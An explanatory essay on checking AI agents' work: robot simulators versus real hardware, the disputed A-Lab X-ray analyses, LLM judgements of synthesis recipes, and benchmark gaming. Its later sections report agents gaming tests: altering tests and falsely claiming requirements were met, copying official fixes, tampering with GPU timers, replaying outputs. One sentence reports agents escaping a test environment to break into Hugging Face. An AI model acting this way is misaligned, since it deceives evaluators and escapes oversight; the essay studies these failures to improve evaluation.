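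Simulator errors are usually less random than this calculation assumes. A simulator with missing physics makes the same error each time it runs a design, so repeating the run doesn't help. Similar designs also tend to have similar errors, and an agent that learns from its scores can move towards the designs that the simulator overrates most. Saving material adds to the problem because it pushes designs closer to the limit. If the physics engine of Jiang and colleagues overstated every margin by 2 points, their agent's search for the narrowest passing column would tend to end on columns that break the limit.

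Still, improvements found with a simulator's help can carry over to the real world. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Digital to Physical*, built an agent that writes and trains control programs for robots and revises them after watching the results. Across four tasks, the agent's programs had an average success rate of 64% in simulation and 68% on physical robots, compared with 53% and 51% for reference programs written by experts. The agent's programs received further training with data from physical robots before the final test, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of optimising against a simulator.

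### Right about the past, wrong about a change

People often validate a simulator by feeding it old inputs and comparing its results with what happened. This can mislead anyone who wants to predict the effects of a change.

In a loan process studied by Abdul-Muumin and colleagues, every past applicant had spent exactly one day completing a form. One simulator written by a language model ignored the recorded durations and always used one day. It reproduced every recorded outcome and passed its platform's check with a perfect score. When it was used to predict what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, it still added a whole day, and the error spread to other applicants waiting for the same staff. More records of the same kind could not have exposed the fault, because the duration never varied in them.

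Simulators written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers to such questions, and 207 of these came from simulators that had exactly reproduced the history of the period in question. Most of the wrong answers (195) were about changing the chance that a case takes one route rather than another, a chance that had also never varied. The system had interpreted all 277 questions correctly, so the errors did not come from misunderstanding them.

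The researchers' tool, Vouch, tests for such faults. For example, if it makes one applicant's task an hour longer, that applicant's record must change and nothing earlier may change. Only five wrong answers passed these checks, although the tool also rejected 7.1% of the correct ones. General tests of whether the output responded to a changed input barely helped, and 205 wrong answers still passed. The useful tests applied the process's rules about routes and staff.

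The rule change that added one worker to a team caused far more errors, making 47.1% of the simulators' answers wrong. Comparing the answers with records revealed these errors only because the new records came from the enlarged team. A manager deciding whether to hire the extra worker wouldn't have those records yet.

### How well do simulators predict real robots?

Robotics researchers can measure a simulator's errors directly by running the same control program, called a policy, in simulation and on a real robot. A policy is usually a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

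Spearman correlation measures how closely a simulator's ranking of policies matches their real-world ranking. It is 1 when the rankings are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. A simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate would still score 1 on both, because neither requires the rates to match.

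*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on 45 table-top layouts, both in simulation and on a low-cost robot arm. None of the policies had trained on real data from that set-up. The best was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol planned the work and Galaxea 0.5, another of the five policies, did the grasping.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
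| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, so the Spearman correlation is 1.00. The Pearson correlation is 0.90. The ranking is less certain than a perfect Spearman correlation suggests, because the last three policies succeeded 11, 8 and 7 times on the real arm, and another 45 attempts could easily reorder them. The success rates were far too high in simulation. Someone who required 60% success would have accepted Galaxea, which succeeded in 67% of simulated attempts but only 53% of real ones.

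Wrong simulator parameters explain part of the gap. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. This caused 5 of the language-model agent's 16 real-world failures. Hickok had also made many of the larger objects smaller in simulation than in reality.

A simulator that works in one set-up may do poorly in another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators with 1,115 attempts on a real arm, again with five policies. The researchers varied the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. The Spearman correlations were:

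| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |

With only five policies, misplacing a few changes the correlation a lot. Under changes of appearance, SIMPLER put the fourth-best policy second and moved two others down a place, which lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.70. The real ranking was also uncertain, because each policy had only five real attempts per task and kind of change. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports a similar result for SIMPLER's software with five other policies. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.60, which means 8 of the 10 pairs of policies were in the right order.

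Ranking two policies wrongly does little harm if they are almost equally good. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies scored higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the first policy succeeded 40% of the time on the real robot and the second 35%, so choosing the second would have lowered the success rate by only 5 percentage points. But their simulated success rates were 37.5% and 73.75%, so anyone who relied on the simulation would have expected the second policy to be much better.

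Simulators can also be too pessimistic. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulator built from scans of the scene ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, but its success rates were never higher than the real robot's. A policy can also behave differently in simulation even when its success rate is similar. *X2Real* (2026) describes a policy that placed a bowl and a spoon smoothly in every real attempt. In simulation it succeeded 80% of the time and often needed several tries. The correlation between simulated and real results in that work was 0.96 for general handling tasks, but 0.84 when precision tasks were included.

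Some newer simulators are world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to generate the next camera image after each movement, without calculating the physics. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between such a model's ranking of eight robot control policies and a public ranking based on real robots. That comparison uses overall scores, so errors on individual tasks can cancel out.

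*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared policies separately on each task and found much weaker agreement. The best of seven world models reached a correlation of 0.60 with success rates in a conventional simulator, whereas repeating the conventional simulation gave 0.94. The world models also missed sudden failures. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%, but four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 such changes, 95% of the predictions understated the effect. These figures don't measure errors about the real world, because the reference was another simulator.

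In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful movements of a real robot arm, ran the altered versions to confirm which failed, and used a world model to predict the outcomes of those failures. In 90% of cases the prediction looked more like success than failure. An agent that used this model to search for good movements would find many that fail in reality. Further training on failed and successful variants lowered the 90% figure to 33%. In a similar test in simulation, the training cut such errors from 80% to 30%, but the share of successful movements wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%.

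## How far does a physical measurement settle the matter?

A physical experiment avoids simulator errors, but a person or program still has to interpret what the instrument records. This is easy in a firmware test, where a pin is either high or low. It is harder when a robot bakes a powder to make a new compound, because working out what the powder contains means interpreting a curve with dozens of peaks.

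The best-known dispute over such a verdict concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab tried to make dozens of compounds in 17 days. The A-Lab used specialised models rather than a general-purpose language model, but any agent that acts on automatically interpreted measurements faces the same problem.

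### From powder to claim

For each target compound, a model trained on published recipes chose the starting powders by analogy with known compounds, and another model predicted the furnace temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for eight minutes. A neural network then identified the crystalline compounds in the product, and another model estimated the amount of each. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab moved on. Otherwise, an algorithm proposed another recipe.

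| Step | Who or what did it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Robots | An ingredient evaporates in the furnace |
| Measurement | X-ray diffractometer | The scan leaves out the angle that matters |
| Raw signal | X-ray detector | Two different structures give almost the same curve |
| Automated analysis | Two trained models | The program overlooks a compound or picks the wrong one |
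| Interpretation | A 50% rule, then the researchers | A known compound counts as new |

The A-Lab had both mechanical failures and mistakes in analysis. Mechanical failures are easier to notice, because a robot that drops a crucible stops and waits for a person. Szymanski and colleagues recorded such interruptions at an average rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. A mistake in the analysis doesn't interrupt the work, but it produces an ordinary-looking percentage that the next recipe depends on.

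### What an X-ray pattern can show

Atoms in a crystal form regular layers. X-rays that bounce off successive layers reinforce one another only at angles where

wavelength = 2 × layer spacing × sin *θ*

The diffractometer records the intensity at each angle, which is conventionally plotted against 2*θ*. A crystalline compound produces a set of peaks, and a mixture produces the peaks of all its ingredients combined in one pattern.

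One of the A-Lab's targets, Mg₃NiO₄, has a layer spacing of about 4.20 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). With the common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, *θ* is 10.6°, so a peak should appear at 2*θ*, or 21.1°. Whether it does depends on where the metal atoms sit. In the predicted structure, every atom has a fixed place, and layers with both nickel and magnesium alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. In a disordered version, the two metals occupy the same positions at random. All the layers then have the same average composition, so the reflections from the in-between layers cancel the peak exactly.

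The A-Lab's sample had no peak at 21.1°. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that it was a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. The sample had the right composition, but its atoms were not arranged as predicted. Pure magnesium oxide has a spacing of 4.214 ångströms and pure nickel oxide 4.172, so the sample's measured spacing of 4.203 implies about 26% nickel, close to the intended 25%.

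### Why a good fit can go with the wrong compound

To analyse a whole pattern, chemists use Rietveld refinement. A program calculates the curve that a proposed mixture would produce, then adjusts the layer spacings, proportions and peak widths until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. The usual score is

*R*wp = √[ Σ *w* (measured − calculated)² / Σ *w* (measured)² ]

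where the sums run over all the recorded angles and *w* gives more weight to the more precise readings. Lower is better.

One small peak can be decisive in identifying a compound but barely change the score. Suppose a pattern has ten strong peaks of height 100, each calculated height is off by 5, and all the weights are equal. The score is √(250/100,000), or 5.0%. Now suppose the proposed structure also requires an eleventh peak of height 5, and the instrument recorded nothing there. The score rises only to √(275/100,000), or 5.2%, although the missing peak may rule the structure out.

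X-ray diffraction sometimes can't distinguish between two possible structures. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin has 50 while antimony has 51, so swapping the two hardly changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues found that the predicted pattern of one ordered lead–tin–antimony oxide was almost identical to that of a known disordered one. For another target, the peak that would distinguish the structures lies at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. A low-symmetry structure also has more adjustable parameters, which can improve the fit even if the structure is wrong.

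The A-Lab's refinement model was trained to lower *R*wp in as few steps as possible. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns of a single compound, then tested it on three mixtures of two other known compounds, and it recovered the right proportions. This tested whether the model could measure how much of a known substance is present, but it doesn't show whether the model would reject a substance that isn't there.

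### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The original paper appeared in November 2023. It claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a 71% success rate (Chemistry World, 2024). Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon publicly criticized the quality of the analysis, then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others in re-examining every result.

Their critique, the paper by Leeman and colleagues, covers 43 compounds, because it includes two that the Berkeley team had obtained by stepping in by hand. The A-Lab paper had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and seven as partial ones, with less than half of the product being the target. Among the 36, Leeman and colleagues found these problems, often several in one compound:

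| Problem | Compounds |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted atomic order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Calculated curve fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| Analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

All but one of the 36 had at least one of these problems. Half of the fits were poor enough for a specialist to reject by eye, so misleadingly good scores explain only part of the failure. Chemists had described the disordered forms of five of the compounds, relatives of the pigment Naples yellow, in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues accepted three compounds as correctly made, all of them already known, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

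The critics' analysis has limits too. They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, don't regard their own fits as definitive, and offered alternative refinements for only some of the compounds.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab with Yan Zeng, had replied in December 2023 to Palgrave's first objections. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach deserved high-level publication. She added that a knowledgeable human still had to work out what the laboratory had made.

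In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* after re-analysing the patterns by hand. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, which confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team also dropped another compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which reduced the number of targets to 57. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

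The critique and the correction use the same X-ray measurements but test different claims, so their error rates conflict less than they seem to. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it yields either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues ask for evidence of the ordered compound that the database predicted. At most 4 of 40 acceptances (10%) were wrong by the correction's standard, while 40 of 43 (93%) could be wrong by the critics' standard.

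Ba₂ZrSnO₆ shows how much the standards differ. Leeman and colleagues explained its pattern as a mixture of 44% of a known barium–tin oxide, 21% of a known oxide in which tin and zirconium share positions at random, and unreacted starting powders. The second oxide has the same composition as the target. By that analysis, the target was present if disordered versions count, but the sample contained no new compound, and the target did not make up half of the product under either standard. The correction doesn't restore that part of the original test either, since the corrected paper reports that many of the 36 samples contain prominent by-products.

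Measuring a sample cannot show whether a compound is new, because that depends on what has already been published. A 2023 paper reported CaFe₂P₂O₉, the one compound that Leeman and colleagues found no fault with, as a natural mineral. That paper appeared after the Berkeley team had submitted theirs.

### Judging 240 syntheses from their recipes

Despite these problems, a carefully checked X-ray measurement is a much better guide to purity than a model's opinion of the recipe. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) measured how good such opinions are. Their company, Altrove, tried to make eight oxides under the same 30 sets of furnace conditions, for a total of 240 syntheses. Three of the oxides had never appeared in the literature, so no model could have read a recipe for them. Seven samples fused to their crucibles, evaporated or were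 lost. For the other 233, software fitted the X-ray pattern and a specialist checked every fit against alternatives.

The researchers then showed GPT-5.6 Sol two recipes for the same oxide, with the same ingredients but different furnace conditions, and asked which would give the purer product. They did this for every pair, in both orders, and left out pairs with equal purity. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To find out what the model relied on, they repeated the test with parts of the recipe hidden:

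| Hidden from the model | Correct, all oxides | Correct, known oxides | Correct, unreported oxides | Chose the hotter recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| The oxide and its ingredients | 68% | 75% | 53% | 88% |
| The furnace atmosphere | 68% | 75% | 52% | 70% |
| All temperatures | 56% | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| All process details | 49% | 44% | 49% | 48% |

(One of the eight oxides counts only in the first column of results. It has a known disordered form and an unreported ordered form, and X-ray diffraction couldn't reliably tell them apart, which is the A-Lab's problem again.)

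Hiding what the recipe was for lowered the model's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while hiding the temperatures lowered it by 16. The model mostly seems to have followed a rule that hotter is better, which suits most of these oxides. It was most accurate on the oxides whose purity rose most consistently with temperature.

Still, the average understates how much the chemistry can matter. One unreported oxide formed only at low temperatures. The model chose correctly in 62% of that oxide's pairs when it saw the full recipe, but in only 25% when the chemistry was hidden. Knowing the compound had stopped it from applying the rule to an oxide that didn't follow it. On another unreported oxide, the model scored 45% even with all the information, slightly worse than guessing. The overall gap between known and unreported oxides could be due to chance, because there were only seven oxides to compare.

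van Tilborg and colleagues also replayed the data as a search in which each ranking method picks three recipes per round. A ranking that always tries the best remaining recipe scores close to 1 and a random one about 0.5. The model scored 0.74, and a fixed rule of trying the hottest recipes first scored 0.72. On the oxide that needed low temperatures, the model scored 0.67 and the fixed rule 0.22. Showing the model the results so far raised its average to 0.78 but made no real difference on that oxide. Even the measured evidence, then, did little to correct the preference for heat where it did the most harm.

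### A campaign run by language-model agents

Some of the A-Lab team later built a second laboratory, inside a sealed box of nitrogen, for materials that react with air. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, used it to look for lithium halide spinels, a family of crystals that might carry lithium ions in solid batteries. Over 53 days the laboratory made 352 samples. Agents based on GPT-5, now an old model, designed 263 of them. One agent looked for surprising results and proposed experiments to explain them, and others looked for patterns and applied them to new combinations of metals.

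A sample counted as a success if it conducted lithium ions well and was more than 80% spinel, with no large unexplained peak. One of the agents' first 75 samples succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of their last 75 (5.33%), so the improvement could be luck.

X-ray diffraction again identified the compounds. Measuring conductivity took another chain of steps. People pressed each powder into a pellet between steel rods and applied an alternating voltage at many frequencies, and a program fitted a simple electrical circuit to the response. The fitted resistance gives the conductivity:

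conductivity = pellet thickness / (resistance × area)

A pellet 1 mm thick with an area of 0.33 cm² and a resistance of 3,000 ohms has a conductivity of about 0.1 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm), which was a good result in this campaign. If the program puts the resistance at half its true value, the calculated conductivity will be twice the true value, even though the instrument recorded the response accurately.

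During the campaign, Fei and colleagues corrected the conductivities of 13 samples. For six, the software had found no clear signal and entered a very low default value, although the noise usually hid a weak signal. For the other seven, it had found a circuit that matched the data numerically but made no physical sense, as can also happen with Rietveld refinement. The software flagged fits for human inspection only when the error exceeded 1.0, and these seven were below that.

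After the campaign, the researchers inspected every X-ray pattern by hand. The automated analysis had identified the main compounds in all of them, a much better result than the critics had found at the A-Lab. But the analysis sometimes fitted several spinels to a single peak, because the crystals in a badly prepared sample lay in the same direction and distorted the peak heights. It also missed some minor impurities whose peaks were weak or coincided with larger ones.

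Fei and colleagues argue that the agents could partly allow for such mistakes, because they received the fit score, *R*wp, and the symmetry of each identified crystal as well as the proportions. This extra information may help when the fit is visibly bad, but it offers little protection against an overlooked impurity, because a small peak hardly changes the score.

### A correct number with an untested explanation

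Impurities can make a conductivity measurement harder to interpret because they can conduct lithium too. One agent designed a spinel containing manganese, iron, yttrium and indium, reasoning that mixing four metals would disrupt their ordering and open more paths for lithium. The sample reached 0.140 mS/cm, more than the agent had predicted, but only 71% of it was spinel. The rest was a lithium–indium chloride of a kind already known to conduct lithium quickly, so the result may not confirm the agent's reasoning.

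Both explanations predict a high conductivity, so measuring a high conductivity can't choose between them. In terms of probabilities, for two explanations A and B,

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

If the result had an 80% chance under either explanation, the ratio of those chances is 1, so the result doesn't change the odds, even with a more accurate instrument.

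The agent that looked for surprises suspected the impurity, and the agents tried repeatedly to remove it but never did so while keeping the high conductivity. Fei and colleagues therefore suggested that the impurity was responsible. This is less certain because a related sample without iron reached 0.119 mS/cm, and the automated analysis reported pure spinel. Either a spinel can conduct that well on its own, or the analysis overlooked a minor compound in this sample, as it did in some others.

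Other explanations went untested. The agents often attributed differences in conductivity to the ordering of the metal atoms, but the laboratory had no instrument that could detect that ordering. After each experiment, another call to the language model judged the explanation by comparing the result with the original reasoning, and wrote a note for later rounds. An explanation that merely fitted the measurements could therefore be recorded as a finding.

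### Testing the explanation as well

Experiments can still help decide between explanations. A follow-up experiment is useful when the rival explanations predict different results. If a result has an 80% chance under explanation A and a 10% chance under explanation B, observing it multiplies the odds of A over B by eight.

The agents designed some experiments of this kind. Replacing some of the iron in a lithium–iron chloride with indium had raised its conductivity from 0.011 to 0.027 mS/cm. The indium left the crystal with less lithium, and the resulting gaps might have helped the remaining lithium move. Alternatively, some of the indium might have formed a separate, fast-conducting compound that X-ray measurements had not detected. An agent proposed testing a sample with the same shortage of lithium but no indium. If a hidden indium compound had caused the increase, the conductivity should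 have fallen back, but it rose to 0.043 mS/cm.

Another agent tried the same change in a manganese compound, where the conductivity rose about 30-fold, from 0.00056 to 0.0175 mS/cm. This is good evidence that the recipe works for more than one metal, but weaker evidence for the gaps themselves, because the new samples also contained more iron or manganese than the originals and nobody counted the gaps. Other chemists reported a similar manganese compound in 1984, which supports the finding but also means that the idea could have been in GPT-5's training data.

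An independent instrument can separate explanations that the original one can't. Leeman and colleagues point to earlier work on phosphates of nickel with zinc or cobalt, metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Neutron diffraction, which relies on scattering from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, showed that the nickel slightly preferred one of the two available positions. Even measuring which elements the crystals contained would have helped with several of the A-Lab's calcium phosphates, because their X-ray patterns nearly match those of compounds without calcium. But such measurements usually average over the whole sample, including by-products.

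The Berkeley team used this approach to explain one of the A-Lab's failures. They suspected that a phosphate ingredient had evaporated in the furnace before it could react. Using an electron microscope that identifies elements by their X-ray emissions, they found that much of the phosphorus had gone, leaving 0.37 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom, compared with 0.66 in the starting mixture.

Tests gave less support to their most common explanation, that the reactions were too slow, which they applied to 11 of the 17 failed syntheses. They heated six of the 11 samples to higher temperatures, and reground and reheated the other five. One compound formed in each group. The remaining nine may need still more heat or time, or the explanation may be wrong for them.

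## How can an agent pass the test without doing what was wanted?

Suppose a test for the heat alarm sets the temperature to 31 °C and checks whether the lamp is on. A bad alarm can pass in three ways. In an honest error, the agent tries to build a working alarm but makes a mistake that the test misses, such as letting the program crash when the sensor comes loose. In a fitted result, the agent builds an alarm that suits the test instead of the storeroom, such as one that lights the lamp only at exactly 31 °C. In interference, the program leaves the lamp off and changes the reading that the test records.

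All three alarms get the same test result, but they call for different remedies. Testing at more temperatures would expose the fitted program but not the interference, because the interfering program could falsify the new readings too. An agent that knowingly falsifies a reading also gives more reason to distrust its other work than one that forgot about a loose sensor.

### Telling a mistake from a trick

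Reviewers often can't tell from the finished work which of these happened, so they need the record of how the agent made it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 3,810 passing attempts on five sets of tasks, many of them in software. They call a pass unearned if the work doesn't show the ability that the task is supposed to test. They call it a violation only if the record also shows that the agent knowingly bypassed the evaluation or misrepresented its work, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. A pass that results from an honest error is therefore unearned but not a violation.

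In one case, a task required a version field to default to "1.0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote code that did this, but some existing tests failed because they required the field to be empty. The agent removed the default, which made the tests pass, and reported that it had verified every requirement. This was a fitted result and a violation, because the agent had seen that the code no longer met the specification. If it had forgotten the default, the finished code might have been identical, but the pass would have been an honest error.

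In a less clear case, GPT-5.5 had to write a program that drew a given picture with a similarity of at least 0.99. Its first result reached 0.988, so the agent compared the two pictures, found the wrong pixels in one row and added a correction for exactly those pixels. This raised the similarity to 0.994. The correction looks like fitting the program to the test, but it could also be a clumsy repair. Luo and colleagues classed the pass as unearned but found too little evidence to call it a violation.

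The system first scans each record for suspicious actions, such as opening files that belong to the grader. One language model then gives a verdict and a second argues the opposite case. If they disagree, a third model decides. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 attempts and agreed on 31. The system matched their label on all 31. It therefore seems reliable on clear cases, but the researchers disagreed on about a fifth of the sample.

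### Copying the answer

Many of the violations involved an agent that found the solution instead of working it out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination: the agent uses information that the evaluators did not mean to provide and that it would not have in a realistic setting. In SWE-bench Pro, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, the project's stored history sometimes contained the official fix. Luo and colleagues counted the tasks on which each model had an unearned pass:

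| Model | Tasks passed | With a violation | Unearned, no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

(The OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on different selections of tasks. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and the others had one.)

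Between GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, unearned passes without a violation almost disappeared and violations became common. The newest models then largely stopped committing violations. The reason is uncertain, because the runs differed in how easily an agent could reach the history or the internet. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but that explains little of the drop, because on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had 24 violations and Fable 5.1 had four.

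A copied fix usually works, so a company that only wants the bug repaired may lose nothing. But the score can mislead anyone who uses it to predict how the agent will do on a new design, which has no published answer. One engineering task asked for a file describing the links and joints of an ABB industrial robot, based on the shapes of its parts. Three models passed by finding an existing description online, which gave little evidence that they could do the geometry. Luo and colleagues then blocked internet access and gave each model three new attempts. Only one attempt succeeded, by Fable 5, which worked out the joint positions from the shapes and matched the reference on all 11.

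According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### GPU code and the timer

GPU kernels give an agent more ways to game the test than most engineering work does. The test measures speed as well as correctness, and the agent can submit many versions. The kernel also runs on the same machine as the timer, often inside the same program, so the agent's code may be able to interfere with the timer.

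In March 2026, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, published 235 kernel tasks taken from 124 AI models. Each task supplies a correct program, and the agent has to write a faster one. The evaluator compares the outputs on random inputs, allowing for small rounding differences, then times the kernel 50 times in each of three trials on an Nvidia B200 processor. It scores the result against a limit, the shortest time in which the processor could do the necessary arithmetic and move the necessary data:

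score = (baseline − limit) / [(time − limit) + (baseline − limit)]

Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50. A kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. A kernel that hides most of its work from the timer, so that the timer records 52 microseconds, scores 0.96 even if it is no faster than the baseline.

Lin and colleagues ran a team of agents on all the tasks and rejected 589 submissions for gaming, or 14.5% of the total:

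| What the submission did | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Altered the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work from the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Replayed stored outputs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other types | 29 | 0.7% |

Lower precision makes arithmetic faster. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and a 16-bit one about three, so in 16-bit arithmetic 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048. A test with small random inputs and a generous tolerance may not reveal the loss. This is a fitted result, and the most debatable type. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks don't need full precision, and they allow the change under certain conditions. If this type were excluded, the rejected share would be about 8%.

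Replaying outputs is another way of fitting to the test. The evaluator times the same calculation repeatedly, so a kernel can calculate the answer once, store it and return it during the timed runs. The answer is right each time, but the program would be useless in a real application, where the inputs keep changing.

The other two main types interfere with the timing. An agent can alter the timing functions so that the timer gives a false number. It can also hide work by putting it in a different GPU queue, because the queues run independently and a timer that measures one doesn't count work in another.

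Even here, the code alone may not show whether the agent meant to cheat. In one submission, the agent used a feature that records a sequence of GPU jobs so that the processor can replay it with little overhead. The first pass gave the right answer, but the recording was empty because the kernel had run in a different queue. The timed replays therefore did nothing and took almost no time. Lin and colleagues describe this as a sophisticated exploit, but a programmer could make the same mistake by accident. Anyone deciding whether to use the kernel should reject it either way, but the agent's motive matters more to someone deciding whether to trust its other work.

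The 14.5% comes from one system of agents and includes only gaming caught by the checks, which combined tests during the run with a language model that read the code. The checks may have missed some gaming and wrongly flagged some of the 589 submissions.

### What models learn when gaming pays

In training, a trick that works once can become a habit. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models on tasks from KernelBench, whose original tests were already too lenient about correctness. An incorrect kernel earned nothing, and a correct one earned

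reward = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)

An exact copy of the reference program earned 1.3, more than the 0.9 earned by a genuine kernel that ran at 60% of the reference's speed. An early 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference, or wrapped its own faulty code so that the reference ran when that code failed.

Training scores each attempt at a task relative to the others, so it reinforces such a trick more strongly when the model is weak and few honest attempts succeed. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts are honest failures and one is a copy that earns a reward of 1.3. Under the advantage formula that ChipSeek also uses, the copy gets 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26, which pushes the model strongly towards copying. If seven honest kernels had also earned 1.3, they and the copy would each have got 1.0.

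Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could write more working kernels. On tasks that combined several operations, the model still took a shortcut by rewriting only the simple ones and leaving the slow ones, such as convolutions, to the existing library. This continued until the researchers stopped rewarding any answer that used those library functions.

A flaw in KernelBench could let an incorrect kernel pass even if the agent had not tried to cheat. The evaluator ran the reference program first, and the new kernel could then be given the same output memory. If the kernel filled in only half of the output, the other half still held the reference program's correct answers, and the kernel passed. Running the new kernel first removed the problem.

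AutoTriton trained a model to write kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, and gave no reward to answers that lacked the label marking a Triton kernel. The model sometimes wrote a kernel with the right label but never used it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), who later trained their own models to write Triton kernels, report in *Dr. Kernel* that they found cheating in about 10% of the AutoTriton model's answers on the simplest KernelBench tasks.

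In their own training, they recorded which kernels ran and treated an answer as wrong if none did. The share of cheating answers from their larger model fell from about 20% to about 3% on the middle level of KernelBench. When they trained a smaller model without this check for comparison, its kernels stopped improving after about 50 steps. The fall in cheating presumably covers only the kinds that the check can recognise.

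Liu and colleagues call a milder form of gaming "lazy optimisation". The model writes a correct kernel and uses it, but only for a trivial part of the task. In one example the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the time the GPU spent on the task. Such answers can still count as successes if the program only has to be at least as fast as the original. On the middle level, 30.6% of AutoTriton's answers met that standard, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast. A search for cheating would not reject a lazy answer, because nothing in it is false.

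Even a real speedup can depend on a weak baseline. On the same tasks, 25.6% of the answers from Liu and colleagues' larger model were at least 1.2 times as fast as the ordinary reference program. When they compiled the reference with PyTorch's own optimising compiler, the figure fell to 1.9%. For GPT-5, now an old model, it fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. An engineer who already uses that compiler would gain very little from most of these kernels.

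### Two circuits that evolved on real hardware

Timing a kernel on a real GPU is a physical test, and designs could overfit to physical tests long before language models existed. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search program to design a circuit on an FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a small corner of the chip and no clock signal. The program loaded each candidate onto the real chip, measured how well the output voltage separated the two tones, and made new candidates by combining and altering the best ones. After a few thousand generations, one candidate separated the tones perfectly.

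Some of the circuit's cells had no wired path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit perform worse. They probably influenced their neighbours through the chip's power supply or its electric fields. The design also performed worse in another part of the chip and on other chips of the same type, and it was reliable only over roughly the temperature range in which it had evolved.

The measurements were correct, and Thompson's circuit did distinguish the tones. But they covered only one corner of one chip in one laboratory, while an engineer would normally want a design that works on any chip of that type. A physical test shows only how the tested object behaves, and a search may use any property of that object, including ones that vary from chip to chip. Similarly, Baronio and colleagues note that their measured kernel speedups apply only to the array sizes and GPU model they tested.

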